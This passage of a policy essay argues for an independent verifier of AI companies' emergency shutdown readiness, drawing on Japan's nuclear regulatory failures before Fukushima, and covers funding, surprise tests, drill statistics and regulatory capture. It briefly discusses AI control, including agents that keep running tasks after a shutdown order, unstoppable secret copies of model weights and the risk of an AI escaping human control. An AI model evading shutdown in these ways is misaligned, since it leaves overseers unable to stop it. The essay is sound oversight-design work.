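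| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing costs | OpenAI, by agreement with each | Selected models and records | OpenAI may request redactions and delays | No |
| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | British government | The institute, within what companies allow | Voluntary | Depends on agreements with companies | No |
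| EU code of practice | The company chooses evaluators | Usually the company | The code and the company | Enough for the evaluation | The company may redact public summaries | Not by themselves, but the Commission can issue orders |
| California's SB 53 | No outside evaluator required | Not applicable | The company writes its framework | Incident reports to the state | The company may redact published documents | The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework |
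| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | No outside evaluator required | Not applicable | The company writes its framework | Incident reports to the state | The company may redact published documents | The state can fine violations |

### Nobody has to watch a shutdown

None of the published terms for these checks include a shutdown test witnessed by an outsider. No company has to stop a model while an outsider times it, confirms that every copy has stopped and tries the agent's old access keys. No one has to show that a hospital or power company can manage without the model, either. METR's team at Anthropic could perhaps ask to see a test, since it can examine how safeguards work.

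In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" of every copy they controlled. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and to hire an independent auditor each year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires neither a shutdown capability nor an independent audit.

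The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to asking an auditor to certify that a model is safe, but a much weaker objection to a shutdown test, which reports how many minutes the shutdown took and what kept running.

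### How much the companies influence their overseers

The research on industry influence mostly describes how capture might happen. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers consider, and 13 named direct advocacy. Seven mentioned cultural capture through status, which is close to Kwak's idea. These are informed opinions about where to look for capture and do not prove that companies changed any particular rule.

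Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, reported in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model developers had special workshops with the people drafting the EU code, while other participants had fewer chances to be heard. Unequal access is a fair complaint whatever the final text contains, although drafters do need to hear from engineers.

New York provides a better test. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it. Before signing the act in December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and to bring the text closer to California's. These changes moved the law towards what the industry wanted. However, Hochul had other reasons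 for a milder law. Matching California would spare companies two sets of rules, and President Trump had just signed an order against state AI laws. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this evidence suggests capture but does not prove it.

The industry has also shown legislators that it might spend money against them if they oppose it. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a political fund with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

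Outside evaluators face less visible pressures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this admission in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers "No". Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. METR also has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away its access at any time.

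The last point is hard to answer. The social ties are a reason for suspicion, but Gyges does not show that they have softened any of METR's conclusions. METR also publicly criticised Anthropic's August 2026 risk report when the company could still have blocked publication. People who understand these models well enough to evaluate them also tend to know the people who build them. Japan's NRA has the same difficulty with engineers on loan from power companies.

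Many of these checks depend on METR. According to its website, METR works inside Anthropic, has an agreement with OpenAI, partners with the UK institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If METR misses a problem, several supposedly separate checks may miss it too, just as one flood can disable every generator in the same basement.

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from pollution control in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution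 limit, and the factories cut their emissions. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much the central fund achieved by itself. Chimney emissions are also easier to remeasure than most of what an AI evaluator examines.

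## What independence a verifier of AI emergency readiness would need

Someone has to choose the day of a shutdown test, time it and publish how long it took, and Japan's nuclear history shows many ways to influence that person. That history suggests ten requirements for a verifier, a body that witnesses tests, inspects records and reports what it finds. All ten are inferences from one country's record. Research on auditors in other industries supports some of them, but nobody has tried them together on an AI company.

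### Separation from bodies that promote AI

NISA belonged to METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power. No ministry with a duty to promote AI should appoint, supervise or pay the verifier, and the verifier's members should be removable only for misconduct or incapacity. The NRA held unrecorded meetings with METI officials in 2022, so the verifier should also publish summaries of its meetings with ministries.

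*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys American bills that would introduce private verifiers. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce, whose main job is to promote American business. The verifiers would be outside the department but would need its approval to stay in business. That would put them uncomfortably close to the position of NISA, which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

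A separate agency costs more and starts with fewer contacts in the industry. It also cannot be completely separate, because armies, tax offices and public hospitals all buy AI, and hardly any part of government is neutral about it. Partial separation is still worth having. The NRA, for example, refused to let Tsuruga 2 restart even though the government wanted more reactors running.

### Funding the company cannot withdraw

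TEPCO hired the experts who checked its inquiry into the accident, and their chairman conceded that they had no authority. An AI company that pays its verifier has similar power over it, because the company can stop paying.

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay fees into a common fund. An administrator whom the companies do not control would choose and pay each verifier, and would reserve some money for repeat tests that no company could veto. They borrow the idea from the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, which collects compulsory fees. As a warning, they cite the credit rating agencies before 2008, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another.

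The pollution experiment in Gujarat is better evidence because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 of the 473 factories were under the new system. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. A verifier should be equally suspicious of an AI company whose shutdowns always take 58 minutes when the limit is 60.

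The fees would fall on companies and probably on their customers. A more serious objection is that one experiment on chimneys is too little evidence to justify a compulsory levy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend no particular payment model for this reason, although they think insurers might be good candidates to pay verifiers because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. But an insurer cares about the losses it covers, and a patient harmed when a hospital's model stops may not be covered by any policy. Kalkar and all three co-authors also belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, a field the fund would pay. Their plan still looks better than letting each company choose and pay its own verifier.

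### Staff who can dispute the company's analysis

NISA accepted the civil engineers' tsunami method without assessing it independently, and its technical support body copied an inspection manual from a fuel manufacturer. A verifier therefore needs enough engineers to repeat part of any analysis a company submits, and it should choose that part without warning the company.

It is hard to say how many staff a verifier would need. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, nearly all of them American, in industries such as aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. Scaled to an AI industry worth $25 billion a year, the medical device regime would have 100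 to 200 staff, the aviation regime 600 to 900, and the nuclear cybersecurity regime 1,250 to 2,000. Stein and colleagues call these figures rough approximations. They did not measure how well the auditing works, so the figures reflect the staffing that governments have funded, which may not have been enough.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. This is the best argument against requiring a new verifier to have expert staff soon, because it could hire them only by taking them from existing organisations. But the argument is weaker for emergency readiness than for model safety. Someone who tests a shutdown mostly needs to understand data centres, networks and emergency planning, and many thousands of people outside the AI companies already do.

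Stein and colleagues think private auditors, under public oversight, could conduct "governance audits", which mainly examine documents and include checks of emergency protocols. That seems right for reviewing a shutdown plan. But a live test can disrupt hospitals and exposes sensitive security details, so by their own criteria a public body is better suited to run it.

### A verifier that chooses what goes wrong

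The last emergency drill before the Fukushima accident ended when workers in the scenario repaired a generator. The verifier, not the AI company, should decide what fails in a test and should be free to make several things fail at once.

The first hours of the real accident suggest what such a scenario might include. According to the National Diet of Japan's report, TEPCO's chairman and president were both away and out of reach, and they had different understandings of how the company's emergency organisation worked. A back-up power line ran to the plant but could not supply Unit 1 because the sockets did not match. Workers read their instructions by flashlight, from a manual with missing diagrams. Each problem was minor for a nuclear accident, and anyone could have discovered the socket mismatch by trying to connect the line beforehand.

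In an equivalent AI test, the company's login system might be down, the executive who can order a shutdown might be on a flight, and one cloud provider might not answer the phone. Outsiders seldom test companies this way. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, the 2026 scoping review, examines audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. Most of these audits had no external, independent auditor, and about two-thirds were only concepts or proposals.

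A company could fairly object that a determined verifier can always invent a disaster nobody would survive. The verifier should publish the kinds of failure it may use, but not the test date or which failures it will combine. It should also write down the scenario and the standard for passing before the test, as Kalkar and colleagues propose for evaluations generally. A written plan keeps the verifier from raising the standard during the test and helps it resist pressure to lower the standard afterwards.

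### Surprise tests and raw records

TEPCO's workers staged a leak test for the regulator, and Chubu Electric showed the NRA only the earthquake simulations it had selected. To make such staging and selective reporting harder, a verifier needs the right to arrive unannounced, watch with its own staff, and read the original machine logs instead of a company's summary.

It need not read everything. Suppose a company has falsified 5 of its last 100 shutdown records and the verifier checks 20 at random against the original logs. The chance that it misses all five is:

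(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) = about 0.32

The verifier would therefore catch at least one false record about two times in three. But the company must not be able to alter the logs to match the false records.

Some of the records a verifier needs will belong to other companies, because many models run in rented data centres. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside software developer for its data and could not give the state's auditors complete figures on time. A verifier with a right of access only to the AI company's own records would face the same problem.

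Scholars disagree about what should happen when a company withholds evidence. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should assume the worst if the company has no adequate reason for refusing. Kalkar and colleagues would let an arbitrator settle the dispute, and would have the verifier report "insufficient evidence" if gaps remain. Assuming the worst is better for verifying readiness, because a company that can stop its models should be able to demonstrate it easily. The NRA put the burden of proof on Tsuruga's owner for a similar reason.

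Surprise checks carry risks. Every account that can read a company's logs gives a thief another way in, and an unannounced shutdown could hurt someone who depends on the model. The verifier could limit the harm from shutdowns by stopping only a small, randomly chosen share of the traffic in most tests. It would learn less about a complete shutdown this way, so it would still need to run a full test at least once a year.

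### Deadlines with a default consequence

TEPCO privately postponed its earthquake backcheck by more than six years without any penalty. A deadline for an AI emergency-readiness test should therefore carry an automatic consequence. For example, a company that misses the deadline or fails the test might be barred from releasing a more capable model until it passes.

The White House accord is voluntary, but Illinois has passed a law requiring large developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028, as Kalkar and colleagues note.

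A penalty can be too severe to enforce. If missing a deadline meant switching off a model that hospitals relied on, the penalty would cause the emergency that the test was meant to prepare for, and any government would grant an extension. A ban on new releases is more credible because existing customers lose nothing. It would still cost the company a lot, which would be unfair if a shortage of verifiers were the only reason for the delay. Extensions should therefore be possible, but only after a public vote and with a published estimate of the added risk. The NRA did not provide such an estimate when it moved its anti-terrorism deadline in 2026.

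### Published findings and minutes

NISA kept no record of the tsunami warning it gave the power companies in 2006. For each test, a verifier should publish the scenario, how long the shutdown took and what kept running, along with minutes of its own decisions.

Some of a verifier's findings would help an attacker. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the company and the verifier's supervisors receive the full report, while the public gets a structured statement of what the verifier tested, the result and its limits. This division is reasonable if the public statement always includes the result. Details of an unrepaired fault could be withheld from the public, but only for a fixed period, because a company that can keep a fault secret until it is repaired has less reason to repair it quickly.

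Openness can also make people less frank, so the government's inquiry into the Fukushima accident questioned witnesses in private. For the same reason, a verifier could keep its interviews with employees confidential and still publish everything it measured.

### Protection for people who report problems

The officials who received Kei Sugaoka's report about cracks at Fukushima Daiichi gave TEPCO material that identified him. The NRA learned of the manipulated earthquake data at Hamaoka only because an informant came forward.

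Employees and contractors of an AI company should be able to report concerns directly to the verifier, whatever their confidentiality agreements say. The verifier should not be allowed to reveal who they are, and the law should punish any company that retaliates. Brundage and colleagues also mention paying rewards for such reports. Rewards might bring in more information, but they would also bring in more rumours, each of which would take time to check.

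Keeping an informant's name secret may not be enough to protect them. If only four people know that the shutdown command fails at one data centre, the company can guess who reported it as soon as the verifier asks about it. The verifier can reduce this risk by including that data centre in its next unannounced test rather than opening a formal inquiry, because the company will not know whether the site was chosen by chance.

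### Limits on job moves

Japanese officials could retire into well-paid jobs at the companies they had dealt with, and most of NISA's staff could expect to return to METI. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which a person may not move between the verifier and the companies it tests.

The main drawback of strict independence rules is that experts are scarce. Japan's NRA has trouble recruiting experienced engineers, and a strict rule at an AI verifier could exclude many of the people who know how AI systems run. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a recent employee of an AI company could do a narrow technical job on an audit but not lead it, and lead auditors could not own shares in the company. It is probably right to be strictest about lead auditors, because they decide what goes into the report.

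Shares in AI companies deserve as much attention as jobs there. A former employee's stake may be worth more than years of a verifier's salary, and a bad report could reduce its value the same day. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who owns shares in the company being assessed, or whose close family does. They would also bar verifiers from selling advice to the companies they assess, as American law already bars financial auditors from selling many services to the companies they audit.

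Neither rule prevents people who trained together and share friends from seeing a problem in the same way. The scarcity of AI experts may be a small advantage if it leads a verifier to hire from hospitals, power grids and telephone networks. Those employees would have fewer friends at the AI companies and may ask questions that an AI engineer would consider too obvious.

### Oversight by a legislature

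The Diet never created the permanent supervisory committee that NAIIC recommended. An AI verifier should report each year to a legislative committee that can summon its staff and obtain its records, because a verifier that nobody checks may gradually become as close to the AI companies as NISA did to the utilities.

Legislators rarely know enough to do this alone. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a 2026 paper on American agencies that use AI, proposes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, should examine the agencies' AI systems from outside. It warns that auditors who work inside the agency they audit may share its blind spots. The same office, or its equivalent in another country, could test the verifier by secretly arranging with a company to plant a fault, then checking whether the verifier finds it. Kalkar and colleagues mention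 that forensic laboratories already test their analysts with disguised samples.

Politicians may be easier to influence than engineers, and AI investors already finance a political fund. Giving opposition parties the right to call hearings and demand documents would reduce the danger of such influence, but it wouldn't help if all the large parties wanted the same thing.

### A yearly shutdown drill

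Suppose a law requires an AI company to halt a certain model at every site within 60 minutes, once a year. This may not be especially difficult. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the systems are contained in data centres. But a company that ran its own drill could make it much easier than an emergency:

- It could choose a quiet Sunday and have every expert at their desk.
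- It could count only its own data centres and leave out customised versions of the model on rented machines.
- It could start the clock when a manager gives the order, although in an emergency the staff would first have to notice the problem and find that manager.
- It could stop the clock when the model accepts no new requests, while agents continue with the tasks they already have.
- It could warn its customers a week earlier, so that they have switched to another model.

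None of these tricks requires lying, and a law can prevent some of them with careful definitions. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 defined a "full shutdown" to include the model's training and every derivative the developer controlled, and required operators of computing clusters to be able to carry out such a shutdown. The other tricks are harder to rule out in advance, so the verifier should choose the test day and do the timing.

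The company could also practise in private and report only its best attempt. If a shutdown fails half the time and the company tries five times, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.5⁵ = about 0.97

Now assume that the company does none of this. Every drill is a fair sample of real emergencies, and the company passes ten years in a row. Let p be the true chance that a shutdown fails. The chance of ten passes is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the results at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce ten passes only one time in twenty:

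(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = about 0.26

After ten yearly drills without a failure, the public still could not rule out that the shutdown fails about one time in four. The true rate may be far lower, but ten drills are too few to show it. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 per cent would take 59 straight passes in yearly drills, and the company would have replaced the whole system many times by then.

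Monthly drills would reach 59 in just under five years. Testing one random site a week would produce results faster and disturb few customers, but it could not reveal a fault that all the sites share. The verifier needs both kinds of test. It should also publish how long each shutdown took, because a series of 12-minute shutdowns is much more reassuring than a series of 58-minute ones, even though both would pass.

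Even a perfect shutdown may not end the emergency. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a dangerous process may involve several systems and organisations, and that other people or programs may already have acted on its results. The drill should therefore include some of those organisations. Cloud providers could practise cutting off the model without the developer's help, since *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that they can suspend access to the hardware. In the same hour, the verifier could visit a hospital that uses the model and check whether its staff can do the work by hand.

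### What a contract can do without a law

An AI company could grant many of these powers to a private auditor now, by contract. But the contract could not bind people who did not sign it, and the company could refuse to renew it.

| Requirement | A contract could provide | Only a statute could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from promoters | An auditor that does no work for bodies promoting AI | Protection from dismissal for members of a public verifier |
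| Secure funding | Several years' payment in advance | Compulsory fees from every large company |
| Technical staff | Paid time to repeat the company's analysis | A permanent public staff |
| Choice of scenario | The auditor's right to choose | Participation by cloud providers and hospitals that did not sign |
| Surprise tests and raw records | Standing access to sites and logs | Entry when the company objects, and criminal penalties for false records |
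| Deadlines | A promise to delay releases after a failed test | A consequence the company cannot waive |
| Publication | A right to publish without approval | Public records of meetings between companies and ministries |
| Whistleblowers | An exception to confidentiality agreements | Penalties for retaliation |
| Job moves | The auditor's own rules on hiring and shares | The same limits for all verifiers and officials |
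| Legislative oversight | A voluntary yearly report | Power to summon witnesses and documents |

The best private attempt at secure funding may be the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Meta removes from its social networks. Kalkar and colleagues explain that Meta put $130 million for the board's first six years into an irrevocable trust. Meta could not punish the board by taking the money back, but the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

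A law that lets companies choose whether to use a verifier has a similar weakness. In September 2026, California created an official status for independent verifiers. Organisations must show expertise, independence and documented methods to qualify, but developers do not have to use them. The law may raise the quality of verifiers without giving them more work, although it could prepare them for a later law that requires their tests.

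Private contracts are still worth pursuing. A company that let an auditor choose the scenario and publish the response time would show legislators what such a test costs and make its competitors' excuses harder to believe.

### How far the comparison with reactors holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, many of them about weapons and treaties rather than power stations. Hatz argues that comparing very different things can still be useful, for instance as a warning about what not to do.

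The nuclear and AI industries are fairly similar in the ways that matter for checking emergency readiness. In both, the company holds most of the evidence, a serious failure is rare and mainly hurts outsiders, and precautions cost money now. These conditions gave TEPCO reasons to delay, and they can give AI companies the same reasons.

The most important difference between overseeing reactors and overseeing AI is speed. Japan had about fifty reactors in fixed places, and a regulator could spend years on one of them. AI companies copy their models to new machines within hours and update them constantly. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko notes that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want its conclusions to lapse automatically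 when the conditions behind them change.

A finding about readiness may stay valid longer than other findings, because a new version of a model can behave quite differently and still stop on the same command. But a small change to the software that restarts failed programs can keep that command from working, even if the model stays the same. The verifier should therefore tie its result to the shutdown system and test again whenever the company changes that system.

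Anyone who obtains a model's weights and has enough computers can secretly run a copy in another country. No nuclear regulator has faced this problem, because nobody can copy a reactor that way. A perfect score in the yearly drill proves nothing about secret copies of the model.

Emergency readiness is in one respect easier to check at an AI company than at a nuclear plant. A utility could never cut all power and cooling to a working reactor as a test, but an AI company can stop a model completely and restart it an hour later, and its computers record the time automatically. The inability to rehearse a real disaster partly excused the undemanding drills around Fukushima Daiichi, but AI companies have much less excuse for drills like those.

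The political pressure on a verifier of AI readiness could be worse than it was on Japan's nuclear regulator. The Japanese government wanted nuclear power for energy security, but no rival country gained much if one reactor stayed shut. Governments want AI for their economies and armies, and they fear that other countries will get ahead. A company can use that fear to argue against almost any safety rule. The argument is weak against an hour-long drill but stronger against a rule that delays a new model after a failed test, and consequences like that delay make companies take deadlines seriously.

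Japan is also a single case, chosen because it ended in disaster. Hatz reports that historical comparisons in general have this problem. Other countries may have had regulators equally friendly to industry and no accident, and nobody can rerun Japan's history with a better regulator. The Japanese record can therefore show where a verifier might fail, but not how much safer any of the ten requirements would make the public.
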